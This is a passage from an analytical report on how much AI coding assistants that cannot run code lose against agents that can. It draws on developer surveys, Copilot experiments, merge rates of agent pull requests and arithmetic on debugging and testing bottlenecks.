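- The SAP developers all worked in California and used Java. Twenty-one people can't represent the profession, and they estimated their hours from memory.
- Only 8% of the Microsoft developers who received the survey completed it. Microsoft was also in the middle of a security drive, which may have taken time away from ordinary coding.

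The Microsoft survey also predates most of today's agents. If assistants now write much of the code, developers may spend less of their week writing it and more checking it. That would make running tests more important than either survey suggests.

### Do agents produce more than completion tools?

Studies of real output might show what developers lose when they go from an agent back to a tool that only suggests code, but it would be hard to tell how much of the loss comes from not being able to run code. An agent can also search the whole project, edit many files and work through several steps without waiting for a person, and it often uses a newer model. A company that replaces one tool with the other changes all of these at once.

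Completion tools can save a lot of time on a small, well-defined job. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without. The experiment took place in 2022, when Copilot was mainly a completion tool, so an assistant that only suggests code can be useful even with an old model.

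In an experiment, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues gave SAP developers short tasks that included coding, debugging, documentation and writing unit tests. The developers used Copilot with GPT-4o, whose chat answered questions by default instead of acting as an agent. They worked faster with either inline suggestions or chat than without Copilot, but not when they used both on the same task. They were more likely to complete a task only when they used chat alone.

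The benefit was harder to see in the developers' normal work. Over three days they recorded 445 tasks, 41.6% of which were mainly development. They used AI for 54.6% of these development tasks and found it helpful in 88% of those cases, but they didn't rate themselves significantly more productive with it (a difference of 0.22 points on the rating scale, with a standard error of 0.20). They also found the tasks with AI more mentally demanding, perhaps because they used AI for harder problems.

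Researchers have more data on what agents produce than on how much they add. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 pull requests that five agents wrote for 489 Python repositories by November 2025. Maintainers merged 7,293 of them, or 77%. The rate ranged from 38% for Devin to 90% for Codex, although people may give the agents different kinds of work.

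Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mostly used the agents for repetitive, well-structured tasks. Narrow, clearly defined changes generally had higher merge rates than changes that required a wide understanding of the project. An assistant that cannot run code should be least disadvantaged on these narrow changes, because the request and the files contain most of what it needs. The study doesn't test this, and it doesn't record how often each agent ran the code before submitting a change.

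A large increase in coding may lead to only a modest increase in finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Johnston and colleagues attribute this to the human work that follows coding, which remains a bottleneck.

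Sarkar (2026), in *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work*, used data from an AI programming platform. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary of the paper, agents shift developers' effort from typing code to delegating it. This shift could also happen with an assistant that can write code but not run it, since a developer could still delegate an edit to forty files.

None of these studies isolates the effect of code execution. The closest evidence comes from the bug-fixing experiments, which compared the same models with and without it. Sarıkayak and colleagues' results on performance tasks suggest that better access to files can also account for part of an agent's advantage.

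A company could measure the effect of code execution directly by giving all its developers the same agent and model but letting the agents run code in only half of the teams, chosen at random. It would then compare how many changes each half released over several months, how many of those changes later caused faults, and how long developers spent checking the agents' work. Counting lines of code or pull requests would be a poor measure, because an assistant that cannot run code can still produce both very quickly.

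### Text work that others can check, or a bottleneck?

One reading of the evidence is that most routine work is text work, which other people or machines can check. At least 30% of requests, and probably more than half, are for something an assistant can draft from files. Strong agents fix nearly as many ordinary bugs without execution as with it. Developers and CI servers already test people's changes, so they can test an assistant's too. On this view, a ban on execution makes an assistant only slightly less useful, as long as the company keeps requests small.

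On the other reading, the steps that require running code hold up everything else. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory in which AI raises productivity most when it can carry out an unbroken chain of activities. An assistant that can't run code breaks the chain after every draft. The gap between coding activity and releases fits this view but doesn't prove it, because review, product decisions and a lack of demand can also delay a release.

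Environment problems seem to particularly irritate developers. Kumar and colleagues compared how developers spent their week with how they wanted to spend it. Of the 16 activities, setting up the development environment had the strongest statistically significant link with feeling less productive when it took more time than developers wanted. The effect was small, as an extra ten percentage points of the week was associated with a drop of about 0.16 on a five-level scale. The link may not be causal.

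The SAP hours show how debugging and testing could become a bottleneck. Developers there spend 21.3 hours a week writing code, debugging and running tests. Suppose a team wants each developer to complete twice as many changes in that time. If each change still needs as much debugging and testing as before, those two activities would take 19.4 hours, leaving 1.9 hours to write twice as much code. The assistant would have to cut the writing time for each change by 92%.

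If developers no longer had to spend time running tests, they would have 10.2 hours left for writing. The assistant would then have to cut the writing time for each change by only 56%, which is much easier. An agent that runs the tests itself could free the time developers spend on testing, but so could a CI server that tests each change and sends the results straight back to an assistant that only writes code.

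Debugging is harder to hand over to an assistant that cannot run code. Doubling the number of changes would raise debugging time from 5.6 to 11.1 hours a week, and the developer would still have to step in whenever a clue requires another run.

The better reading therefore depends on the team. The first suits a team that makes small changes to a project with quick, reliable tests. If SWE-chat's unlabelled requests resemble the rest, the assistant can probably finish 70% to 80% of that team's requests with help. The second suits a team whose developers spend much of their time on broken environments, slow programs or faults in production. Such a team might get a draft for most of its requests and still have to do the longest part of the work itself.
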